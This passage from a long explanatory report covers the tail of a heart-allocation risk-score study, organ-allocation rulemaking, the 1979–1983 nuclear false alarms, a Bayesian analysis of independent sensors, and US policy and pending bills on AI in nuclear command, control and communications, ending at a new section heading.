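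The researchers also reordered the lists of real candidates for 45,530 donor hearts from 2019 to 2024, then looked up what had happened to the candidate who now came first on each list.

| Ranking | Six-week mortality of the first candidate without a transplant |
|---|---|
| Current system | 11.2% |
| Risk score within the current structure | 15.7% |
| Risk score across the whole country | 23.0% |

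With the score in the current structure, 67 per cent of the people who received a heart would have ranked lower. A higher percentage is better because the aim is to offer the heart first to the person most likely to die without it.

Parker says the results are "strongly suggestive" that the change could save more lives. They show that the score would put sicker people first, but the extra 4.5 percentage points do not mean 4.5 more lives saved per 100 hearts. The first candidate often doesn't get the heart, because her surgeon can decline it, and the patient who loses his place may die later. The rerun also took every list as it stood, although in reality each transplant would change the next list. UA.News' *A more accurate index for allocating donor hearts developed in the US* notes that the study does not estimate how many deaths the score would prevent or assess survival after transplant,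 which the British liver score tries to predict.

Using measurements would make gaming harder but wouldn't end it. A doctor cannot inflate a patient's recorded bilirubin as easily as she can order a pump, but the score still counts pumps. Leaving pumps out would be unfair to a patient whose blood results look good only because a pump is keeping him alive. Doctors might also time blood tests to raise the score. If exceptions continued unchanged, doctors could use them to bypass the score, which may be why a review described in BioSpace's *DCD Heart Transplant Outcomes Remain Stable During Rapid U.S. Expansion* (2026) recommends standard criteria for exceptions alongside a continuous score.

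### How the network makes a rule

Federal law requires the OPTN to set medical criteria for allocation and to let the public comment on them. A regulation known as the Final Rule also requires, among other things, that every policy be based on sound medical judgement and seek the best use of donated organs. The Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, oversees the OPTN.

A committee of transplant professionals and patient representatives usually drafts the policy. It may ask for general feedback before publishing a proposal, as the network did on the race term in 2021. After the comment period, the committee revises the text and sends it to the board for a vote. For a new ranking, analysts can also simulate how donors, patients and offers would interact over time. The heart score still needs this full simulation, including a check on whether it would disadvantage patients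 with blood type O or long-term heart pumps. The score would eventually be one part of continuous distribution, a planned system that combines urgency and other factors into a single score.

The committees at first made hospitals' participation in the kidney remedy voluntary, because they expected large hospitals to object to the paperwork. The most frequent public comment was that every hospital should have to take part, since otherwise a patient's waiting time would depend on where she had registered. The committees agreed and made participation mandatory. They also required hospitals to write to every candidate twice, once before the review and once with the result.

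The committees were more cautious about checking the hospitals' work. Their working group first wanted each hospital to submit a list of all the Black candidates it had judged eligible and ineligible. This would have required new data collection and another round of public comment, and caused a delay, so the committees settled for a signed statement that the hospital had completed the work. The network can still request documents, and it refers hospitals that break the rule to its professional standards committee. But a signed statement would not reveal that a hospital had searched its records carelessly and found nothing.

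The letters gave patients more information than a credit notice gives a loan applicant. A sample letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) explains what the race term was and how an inflated estimate could make people "appear to be less sick on paper than they actually are". A patient who received this letter could understand what was wrong with the rule and how it had affected her. She could then check the decision using two numbers and a date, and supply any old test her hospital had missed.

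A heart patient cannot check as much. He can compare his own treatment with the published criteria to see whether his status is right, but if someone else moved ahead of him through an exception, the reasons are in that person's medical file, which he cannot see. A score calculated from blood results would raise the same privacy problem, but the network could recalculate it for every candidate without judging a doctor's argument.

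### What people want from a kidney allocation system

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans online about AI in several kinds of decision, including kidney allocation. Most considered accuracy essential. More than half rated each of four other qualities as essential or very desirable: truthful explanations, easily understood explanations, a way to adjust the system's reasoning, and correction of systematic errors or bias. Just over a quarter thought it essential that the system decide as they would with enough time and information, and about a quarter thought this very desirable.

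The participants also ranked six imaginary systems for life-and-death decisions, all equally accurate. Their first choice was a system that reasoned the way they would want to, was easy to understand and could be modified. The same system without the option to modify it came second, ahead of one that was understandable and modifiable but reasoned in an unfamiliar way.

The systems were equally accurate, so participants did not have to decide how many deaths a clearer explanation would be worth. Participants were not selected for being patients, and only 8 per cent were Black, compared with 31 per cent of the candidates in the kidney study. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, because an earlier part described the human-like system as mirroring "a thoughtful, informed person" and the alternative as possibly "foreign".

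A national system could not let each user change its rules, because hospitals with different rules could not share one list. People who want to change the reasoning must go through the committees and public comment, as happened with the race term. That term is also evidence against treating familiar reasoning as a safeguard, since humans came up with the muscle-mass explanation for it and doctors accepted that explanation for about two decades.

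## False alarms in nuclear early warning

An officer who receives a missile warning has only minutes to judge it, whereas transplant centres could restore lost waiting time years later. Three false alarms between 1979 and 1983 show how officers have decided whether to believe a warning. Conventional computers produced these alarms and people judged them, with no machine learning involved.

### How American officers sorted their alerts

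*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes how the American system worked. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, analysed sensor data at its headquarters in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon's command post, the backup for that post, and the command post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which kept bombers on alert. Infrared satellites and a radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers outside NORAD could compare its analysis with the data from those sensors.

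When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a "threat assessment conference". A third kind of conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list four cases that went to the second stage. In one, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. In another, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. The other two began in American computers.

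### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that operators saw the unmistakable pattern of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern was realistic because it came from a test scenario. The GAO, Congress's auditor, explains in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the test data had been fed by mistake into the computers that handled live warnings. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the emergency command plane took off.

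Neither GAO nor Hart and Goldwater record how long the alarm lasted or what the operators checked. Given the layout Hart and Goldwater describe, officers could have found the error by comparing NORAD's analysis with the direct satellite feed, which would have shown no attack. Studying the display more closely would not have helped, because everything on it was consistent with a real attack.

NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.

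### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of an attack. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

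Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers on the displays did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing was happening.

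A failing chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working correctly. NORAD's officers had no screen showing what the other posts were receiving, so they could not see the error.

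On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and caused a second alarm. The bomber crews started their engines again. Testing on live equipment caused both the 6 June alarm and the one in November 1979.

(In a well-known part of the story, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the call in November 1979, but Kimball places it in June 1980 and gives the number of missiles as 2,200. That number fits June better, since the chip was writing 2s among zeros.)

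NORAD changed the filler message, added a program that compared outgoing messages with the data behind them, and installed a screen showing what it sent. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the bombers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that the automated system might still mislead occasionally. According to Time's summary of his memo, he also assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. The false reports continued, according to later testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

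### The Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system, Oko, reported missiles launched from the United States. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. In the usual account, repeated in bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*, Oko reported five missiles, all from Montana, because the satellite had mistaken sunlight for the glow of rocket engines.

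Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* attributes this to a gut feeling, but he also had reasons, including that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also knew the Oko warning system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws on several histories and one journalistic account, describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs. Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. No missiles arrived, which confirmed that the alarm was false.

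The three errors arose at different points in the chain from sensor to screen, so no single check would have caught them all.

| Alarm | Source of the error | Did the attack look odd? | Could the direct sensor data expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computers | No | Yes |
| June 1980 | A chip in the communications equipment | Yes | Yes |
| September 1983 | A satellite's reading of sunlight | Yes, too few missiles | No, only another type of sensor could |

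### What a second type of sensor adds

The US military looks for confirmation from two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, which it calls "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket engine, and ground-based radars then track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. Sunlight on a cloud can register as heat on a satellite's sensor, but there is no missile for radar to track. A second infrared satellite would be a weaker check because, although it might not see the same reflection from its angle, a fire or a jet engine could set off both.

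The benefit can be calculated with some invented numbers. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is one in a million. A sensor raises the alarm in 99 per cent of attacks, and also raises it one time in a thousand when there is no attack. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

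The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, yet its alarm is almost certainly false, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. The alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises the alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 990, and the probability of an attack is then about one half.

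A shared fault removes most of this gain. Let $c$ be the share of the first sensor's false alarms that have a cause which also sets off the second, such as a computer that handles the data from both. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only

$$\frac{0.99}{c + 0.001\,(1-c)}$$

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
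| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

Even if the two sensors share only one false alarm in a hundred, the probability that an attack is real falls from about a half to less than a tenth. Someone who assumed the sensors were independent would therefore be badly overconfident.

If a second sensor detects nothing, that is also evidence. If the radar should have detected the missiles by now and has not, the probability of an attack drops by a factor of about 100, from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. But the officer has to wait for this evidence. Hart and Goldwater put the time between the launch and impact of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and the northern radars would detect it only several minutes after the satellites did. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner.

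Political tension changes the probability of attack an officer should infer from an alarm, even if the sensors stay the same. If an officer in a crisis starts from a probability of one in a thousand, a single alarm raises it to about one half, as two alarms would in quiet times. In the autumn of 1983, an officer could reasonably have started from a higher probability than usual.

Even two types of sensor cannot establish the purpose of a launch. The four missiles the Soviet Union launched in the March 1980 exercise were real, and a satellite and a radar could both have detected them correctly.

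### Why an explanation is not a second sensor

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) expresses a common worry that if nobody knows how an AI system reached its conclusion, nobody can be sure the conclusion is right. But an explanation may not give an officer any more reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose a neural network labels a satellite image as a missile launch, and a feature attribution highlights a bright spot over a missile field. If the spot is sunlight that looks just like a rocket engine, the attribution will highlight it exactly as it would in a real launch. Because the explanation is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't change the odds of a real launch. An officer who counted it as a second alarm would raise their estimate of that probability from one in a thousand to one half without any new evidence.

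An explanation can make a false alarm more convincing even if it is perfectly faithful. During NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, a faithful explanation of the display would have described flight paths and targets typical of a Soviet attack.

An explanation can still be useful, because an alarm conveys much less than the data behind it. If the officer sees only the word "launch", it helps her to know that the label rests on one bright spot, seen by one satellite when sunlight was striking the clouds at a low angle. The explanation only describes the same evidence in more detail, but it gives her reason to check the angle of the sun and wait for the radar.

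The most useful explanation in 1979 would have been a statement of where the data came from. "No live sensor has reported these missiles" would have been enough. In June 1980, the explanation would also have had to describe the right output. NORAD's analysis had correctly found no missiles, so a faithful explanation of that analysis would not have accounted for the numbers on SAC's screen. SAC's officers needed an explanation that covered the whole route to their display, including the communications equipment.

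Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from several sensors, reducing false positives and confirming threats faster. A model could well weigh ambiguous signals better than a hurried officer. But if satellite and radar data both reach her through one model, a fault in that model can cause errors in both, like the computer in the example. She keeps the benefit of two sensor types only if she can also see the separate reports from each. SAC's officers had such access in 1980 and used it to reject the warning.

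### How the military tests missile warning

US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011 and released a redacted version in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, notes that a newer version may have replaced it. Under the instruction, warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in a region, commanders accept more false reports in return for faster warning, because the missiles arrive so soon. Both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground stations.

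After each event, analysts evaluate regional warning against ten measures. The released version of the instruction withholds them, but Hayes relates them to factors such as how quickly a report reached its users, how long a second type of sensor took to confirm it, and how much time was left before impact. The instruction also defines the errors that staff must report. A "false report" is a report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" occurs when the operator does not release a report of a real event that met the criteria. Staff must also report announcing one missile as two or assigning a missile to the wrong category.

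For attacks on North America, the instruction grades each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers. Green requires at least 75 per cent, yellow at least 25 per cent, and anything less is red. A sensor type graded green can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered, where the officer may have no second sensor type to consult.

In peacetime, operators of the regional system must take two actions to release a warning, such as pressing the release button twice. This protects against an accidental press but not a mistaken belief, because the same person can take both actions, and a site commander may reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis.

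The sensors routinely detect missile launches. Hayes cites 6 to 20 on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, and there may be hundreds in a day during a war. These launches test whether the system detects a missile and how fast it reports it, but not whether officers would recognise a nuclear attack. The instruction itself states that staff can adjust the balance between detecting events and issuing false reports but can never eliminate false reports. Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the demand for unambiguous warning, and calls designing a system around such a demand "likely often misleading if not delusional".

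A separate instruction from 2020 covers tests of weapons and launch procedures. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, explains that these tests measure the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The tests begin with the order, so they do not examine whether the warning behind it was true. Hayes also finds no measures suited to AI and proposes adding rates of false positives and false negatives, resistance to inputs designed to deceive the model, and the time that people and the system take to work together.

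### How much the Petrov case proves

Petrov's decision, often cited as proof that a human must judge the warning, is a single case that people remember because it ended well. He made a good decision under pressure, but it is unclear how much depended on it. Soviet officers had procedures for verifying alerts, and the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing, so war might not have followed even if he had reported the alarm as real.

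Even with the American cases added, the record contains no nuclear attack, so it cannot show whether people can tell an attack from a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and in all 147 conferences about possible threats. The controllers had recognised bad data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data like those of June 1980.

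Petrov also knew his system's software better than most users know theirs. In the experiments on automation bias, many experts followed wrong advice. Human mistakes contributed to the alarms too. GAO traced the November 1979 failure to faulty procedures, not broken equipment.

The reasons behind each decision are better evidence than the outcome, because one can ask what the same check would have shown in a real attack. SAC's comparison with the direct sensor feed passes this test, because in a real attack the sensors would have reported missiles, giving the officers grounds to believe the warning. Petrov's argument about numbers passes only in part. It would have led him to accept a warning of a massive strike but reject a true warning of five missiles launched by accident or aimed at the Soviet leadership.

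## Rules for AI in nuclear command

Officers at Strategic Air Command could reject the false warning of June 1980 because they also had a direct feed from the sensors. No public American rule on AI guarantees that officers will keep such a feed if a machine-learning model starts combining the data. The rules focus on the launch order, which a person must give, and hardly address whether that person can check the assessment behind it.

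### Where a model could enter

In a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, distinguishes command from the systems that make it possible. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which includes planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and giving orders. NC3 is the means he uses to do this. A government can truthfully promise that only the President will exercise command even if AI models in NC3 determine much of what he knows when he does.

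In *On the Precipice* (2026), the space policy specialist Peter Hays describes what AI could do at most points between a sensor and a presidential order. (He is not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instructions.) *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on an unclassified workshop with 30 specialists, adds other uses.

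| Step | What a model could do | What is public about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Label a heat source or radar track as a missile | Automated since the 1970s; machine-learning software in development |
| Assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Rule-based software in use; the Pentagon sought AI software in 2026 |
| Advice | Predict an adversary's reactions and suggest options | Strategic Command is exploring AI to speed up human decisions |
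| Decision to launch | Authorise the launch | No evidence that any state does this |
| Sending the order | Verify identities and route messages around jamming | A possible use |
| After a strike | Estimate which forces have survived | A possible use |

Public accounts seem to disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. Participants in the workshop, held seven months earlier, concluded that parts of the American system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Much of the difference comes from the definition of AI. The participants included "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people, such as those that merge data from several command centres. They thought the United States was probably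 exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI.

Northrop Grumman was developing missile-classifying software for the Space Force, and in 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit called for software that would combine data on space and missile threats and explain its outputs. Neither project is evidence that a model is in operational use. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to integrate AI into the points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where critical decisions occur. The workshop's participants said that much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, which gives the government some time to decide where AI belongs.

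A model can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find objects in surveillance images. Suppose such a system wrongly reports missile launchers leaving their bases, and an analyst passes this on as a sign of preparation for war. An officer who believed the report would find the next alarm far more convincing, just as they would during a political crisis. That alarm might come from a conventional sensor, so inspectors would find no AI in the nuclear warning system. Shanahan fears that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view of events.

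Specialists also differ on which uses of AI are dangerous. The workshop's participants saw little risk in using it for maintenance, logistics and early warning, and placed planning, targeting and decision support in a higher-risk group. But they agreed that AI is riskier when people have little time to check its output and few real examples to test it on. By that standard, a machine-learning model that identifies nuclear attacks belongs in the higher-risk group. Early warning's low rating makes sense only for the older, rule-based software the participants had in mind.

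### What the rules require

The main American provision is Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual defence act that became law in December 2024. It sets a national policy that AI should not compromise three safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use.

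None of these safeguards covers the judgement that an attack is under way. The section mentions early-warning networks only as something AI could help secure, and cautions generally that AI must not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. A crew member who turned a key on a valid order would have taken a positive human action, whatever had led the President to give it. The section does not require anyone to receive an explanation. As a statement of policy, it also creates no test for new systems and assigns no official to apply one.

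Strategic Command has made a broader promise. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use, as Hays reports. "Informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used nearly the same words in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, without mentioning AI. According to Shanahan, the US State Department included them in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. Even the broader promise does not specify what the human in the loop must know or be able to do.

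In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding and sets no standard for the information on which a leader acts. According to the workshop report, four of the five major nuclear powers, all except Russia, have made similar statements, but there is no shared understanding of what human control means in practice.

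The most recent agreement dates from September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. According to the White House account quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages mention neither nuclear command nor explanations. Xi urged that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), while Trump resisted curbs on the technology.

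An incident channel might still help with a false alarm, if the two governments let officials use it for that. But a Chinese official asked about an apparent launch would probably deny it whether or not it was real, so the Americans would learn little from the denial alone. The channel would be more useful if the official could give them details they could check, such as the time and path of a test flight.

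The Pentagon's rules come closer to requiring an explanation. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, including traceability. Under that principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable. This would help someone examining the model as a whole or investigating an accident, but it does not entitle a warning officer to an explanation of a particular output. The Pentagon also decides who counts as relevant personnel and how much understanding is appropriate.

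Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Because the directive applies to weapons, software that only labels a satellite image as a launch would normally fall outside it.

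The policy may change. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating". His reasons, as reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, included new threats, lessons from the conflict with Iran and the autonomous parts of a planned missile defence, but not nuclear warning.

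### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Several senators proposed stricter rules in 2026. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three bills by Democrats, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version into the 2027 defence authorisation act.

| Proposal | Nuclear provision | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), March | Bans AI from authorising a launch | Human authorisation for lethal strikes by autonomous systems |
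| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June | Restricts AI in nuclear use, including a ban on AI for nuclear targeting | Senior approval for "high-consequence actions" involving AI |
| Schiff's HALO Act, June | Bans the removal of humans from decisions on nuclear use | Records of decisions and target selection; a new review after major changes to the AI |
| Senate committee's defence act, June | Bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate | Records of target-selection data and logic; a register of failures and near misses |

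None of these proposals had become law by early December. Committees in both chambers had approved their versions of the defence act in June, by 44 votes to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that the committees' leaders were still negotiating a joint text. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, published in November 2026, described the act's outlook as uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran and the little time left. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers and could introduce their bills again.

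The ban on AI launch decisions would give existing policy the force of law. It would change little in practice, since no American official has publicly proposed letting AI decide on a launch. A bipartisan group of legislators sought such a ban in 2023.

The record-keeping duties could matter more. An investigator could use the audit trail to establish why a system had picked a target. However, the committee wrote these duties for target selection, and a warning model does not select targets. Whether the duties would also apply to warning models depends on which systems the final text covers.

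Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI for nuclear targeting goes further than the committee was willing to, and her category of high-consequence actions might be broad enough to include warning. Senior approval would be useful when the Pentagon is deciding whether to install a model, because officials would have months to examine it. It would be far less useful after an alarm, when a senior official would have the same few minutes as everyone else and possibly the same model output.

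### Holding the decision without being able to check it

A person can have full authority over a decision and still contribute nothing to its accuracy. Suppose a model reports an attack, and an officer accepts or rejects the report. Let $a_1$ be the probability that she accepts a true report and $a_0$ the probability that she accepts a false one. When she accepts a report, the odds that it is true become

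$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

If she sees only the model's report, and false reports look just like true ones, she must accept both kinds equally often. The ratio is then 1, and her acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. With invented figures, if one report in a thousand is true:

| What the officer sees | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Chance that an accepted report is true |
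|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report; she is trusting | 95% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Only the report; she is sceptical | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| The report and separate radar data | 95% | 1% | 9% |

The sceptical officer stops nine in ten false alarms but would also dismiss nine in ten real attacks. Only the officer with separate data can tell some of the false reports from the true ones. Yet all three cases have a human in the loop and can meet the legal requirement for positive human action.

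Requiring more people to agree would not solve this. The dual keys and multi-person checks that Hays describes in American nuclear procedures protect against a rogue or careless individual, but two people who have read the same false report can both believe it.

A good objection to giving this gap much weight is that presidents have never been able to check a warning themselves. In 1980 President Carter could not have interpreted raw infrared data. He would have depended on NORAD's commander, who depended on analysts, yet nobody concluded that Carter lacked control over American weapons.

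But those people could question one another, and somebody in the chain could look at what the sensors had recorded. A model removes that protection if its output replaces the data and nobody can reconstruct how it reached its conclusion. The President can't reasonably be required to understand the model, but somebody in the chain should be able to compare its assessment with other evidence and get the result to him before he has to decide.

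Separate data will not help if people misread them. As a warning about decisions made too fast, Hays cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but under pressure the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Officers who check a model therefore need practice reading the underlying data. The workshop's participants expected such skills to decline as people came to rely on AI.

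Shanahan would at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Commanders would then know which parts of an assessment to confirm by other means, though not whether the assessment was right. The requirement may be hard to enforce, because text that a model generated for another purpose can end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone recording where it came from.

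### How much AI to allow

Supporters of integration mainly argue that it would give leaders better information and more time. Software that combined satellite and radar data faster than people can would give a President longer to think. It might also recognise debris or reflected sunlight that a tired officer would mistake for a missile. Cotton said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and Congress endorsed its "considered use" in section 1638. These arguments are serious, because keeping the existing warning system is also dangerous if it raises more false alarms or misses more real launches than the new one would.

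The workshop's participants accepted that more time would be valuable but doubted that AI would necessarily provide it, because faster analysis might encourage faster decisions. They also wanted the government to compare AI with other ways of gaining time, including changes in doctrine. For instance, a President who had no plans to launch before enemy warheads landed would not have to decide within minutes of a warning, but would risk losing land-based missiles in the first strike. That change in doctrine would not require anyone to explain a neural network, though better software might gain time without that risk.

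Hays would let AI inform people but not replace them, and would put reliability ahead of speed. He wants systems that still work when parts of them fail, with transparent logic and steps that commanders can easily understand. He also recommends independent audits in which testers try to deceive the system. The audits are the stronger part of this proposal, because explanations did little to help doctors notice when a model was wrong.

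Advocates of tighter limits want Congress to set rules before the Pentagon builds systems that would be expensive to remove. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), Allison McManus argues that the 2027 defence act should contain robust safeguards. Gillibrand's bill would also rule out some uses in advance. A fixed ban is easier to enforce than a requirement that a system be adequately understood, but it could block a warning model that tests have shown to be better than the software now in use.

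Some dangers do not depend on whether anyone understands the model. Shanahan gives the example of AI that could reliably find submerged missile submarines. A country that feared losing its submarines in a first strike might fire earlier, and a more accurate model would increase this fear. Governments may also assume the worst about each other's systems. The workshop's participants worried that one state might believe another had connected its early warning directly to its missiles, and other states would find it hard to verify a statement that humans remain in control.

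Hardly anyone defends letting AI order a launch, so the disagreement is mostly about its use in warning and advice. Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Testers could give officers simulated attacks and false alarms, with and without an AI model, and count how many of each the officers judged correctly.

### Who could test a secret system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes tests of this kind. Five bodies would write the framework: Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

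Under the framework, testers would run a model on data resembling what it would handle in service to find out how often it invents false content. They would measure automation bias by observing operators in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would test security by attacking the system and watching how both the software and its users responded. The proposal does not require an explanation for each output, but its test of automation bias would show whether operators still follow the model when it is wrong, given whatever explanation they receive.

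The proposal would also give DARPA and the digital office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. The council is made up of senior officials from the defence and energy departments and manages the nuclear arsenal. According to the proposal, the council lacks expertise in AI.

Every organisation in this plan belongs to the executive branch, and Strategic Command would help to write the test, apply it and operate the systems that passed. Its officers know the conditions of use and already have access to the secrets, but they would be judging systems that their own command wanted. The plan is only a proposal. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no official process for assessing new uses of AI in NC3, although the workshop was unclassified, so a secret process could exist.

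Congress can supply some outside scrutiny. In 2013 it required the Secretary of Defense to notify its defence committees in writing within 14 days of learning of any "anomaly" in NC3. The statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile define an anomaly as any unplanned, irregular or abnormal event, whatever its cause. Later that year Congress moved the duty to the law governing the council that oversees the system. The duty would probably cover an alarm like that of June 1980. It would not expose a model that gave too much weight to one kind of evidence without causing an event that anyone noticed.

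The defence committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, so most legislators would not receive these notices. The public sees even less. A 2017 law requires each NC3 programme to have a classification guide, which the council that oversees the system approves. The officials responsible for the system therefore help decide what outsiders may learn about it.

Some evaluators could have access to the model without working for the command that uses it. GAO, which answers to Congress, examined NORAD's warning system after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and published its criticisms. It could review a model's test records today if it had the clearances and technical staff. Schiff's bill would add protected channels, some of them anonymous, for personnel to report misuse of AI or concerns about its safety. Their reports could reveal problems that official tests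 missed.

The Pentagon could also publish the tests a system must pass while keeping the data and results secret. Outside specialists could then object if the tests left out, for instance, an exhausted officer or a false alarm that looked exactly like an attack, though they still could not tell whether the system had passed.

The Senate committee's text makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for testing covered systems under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

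## Language models as crisis advisers

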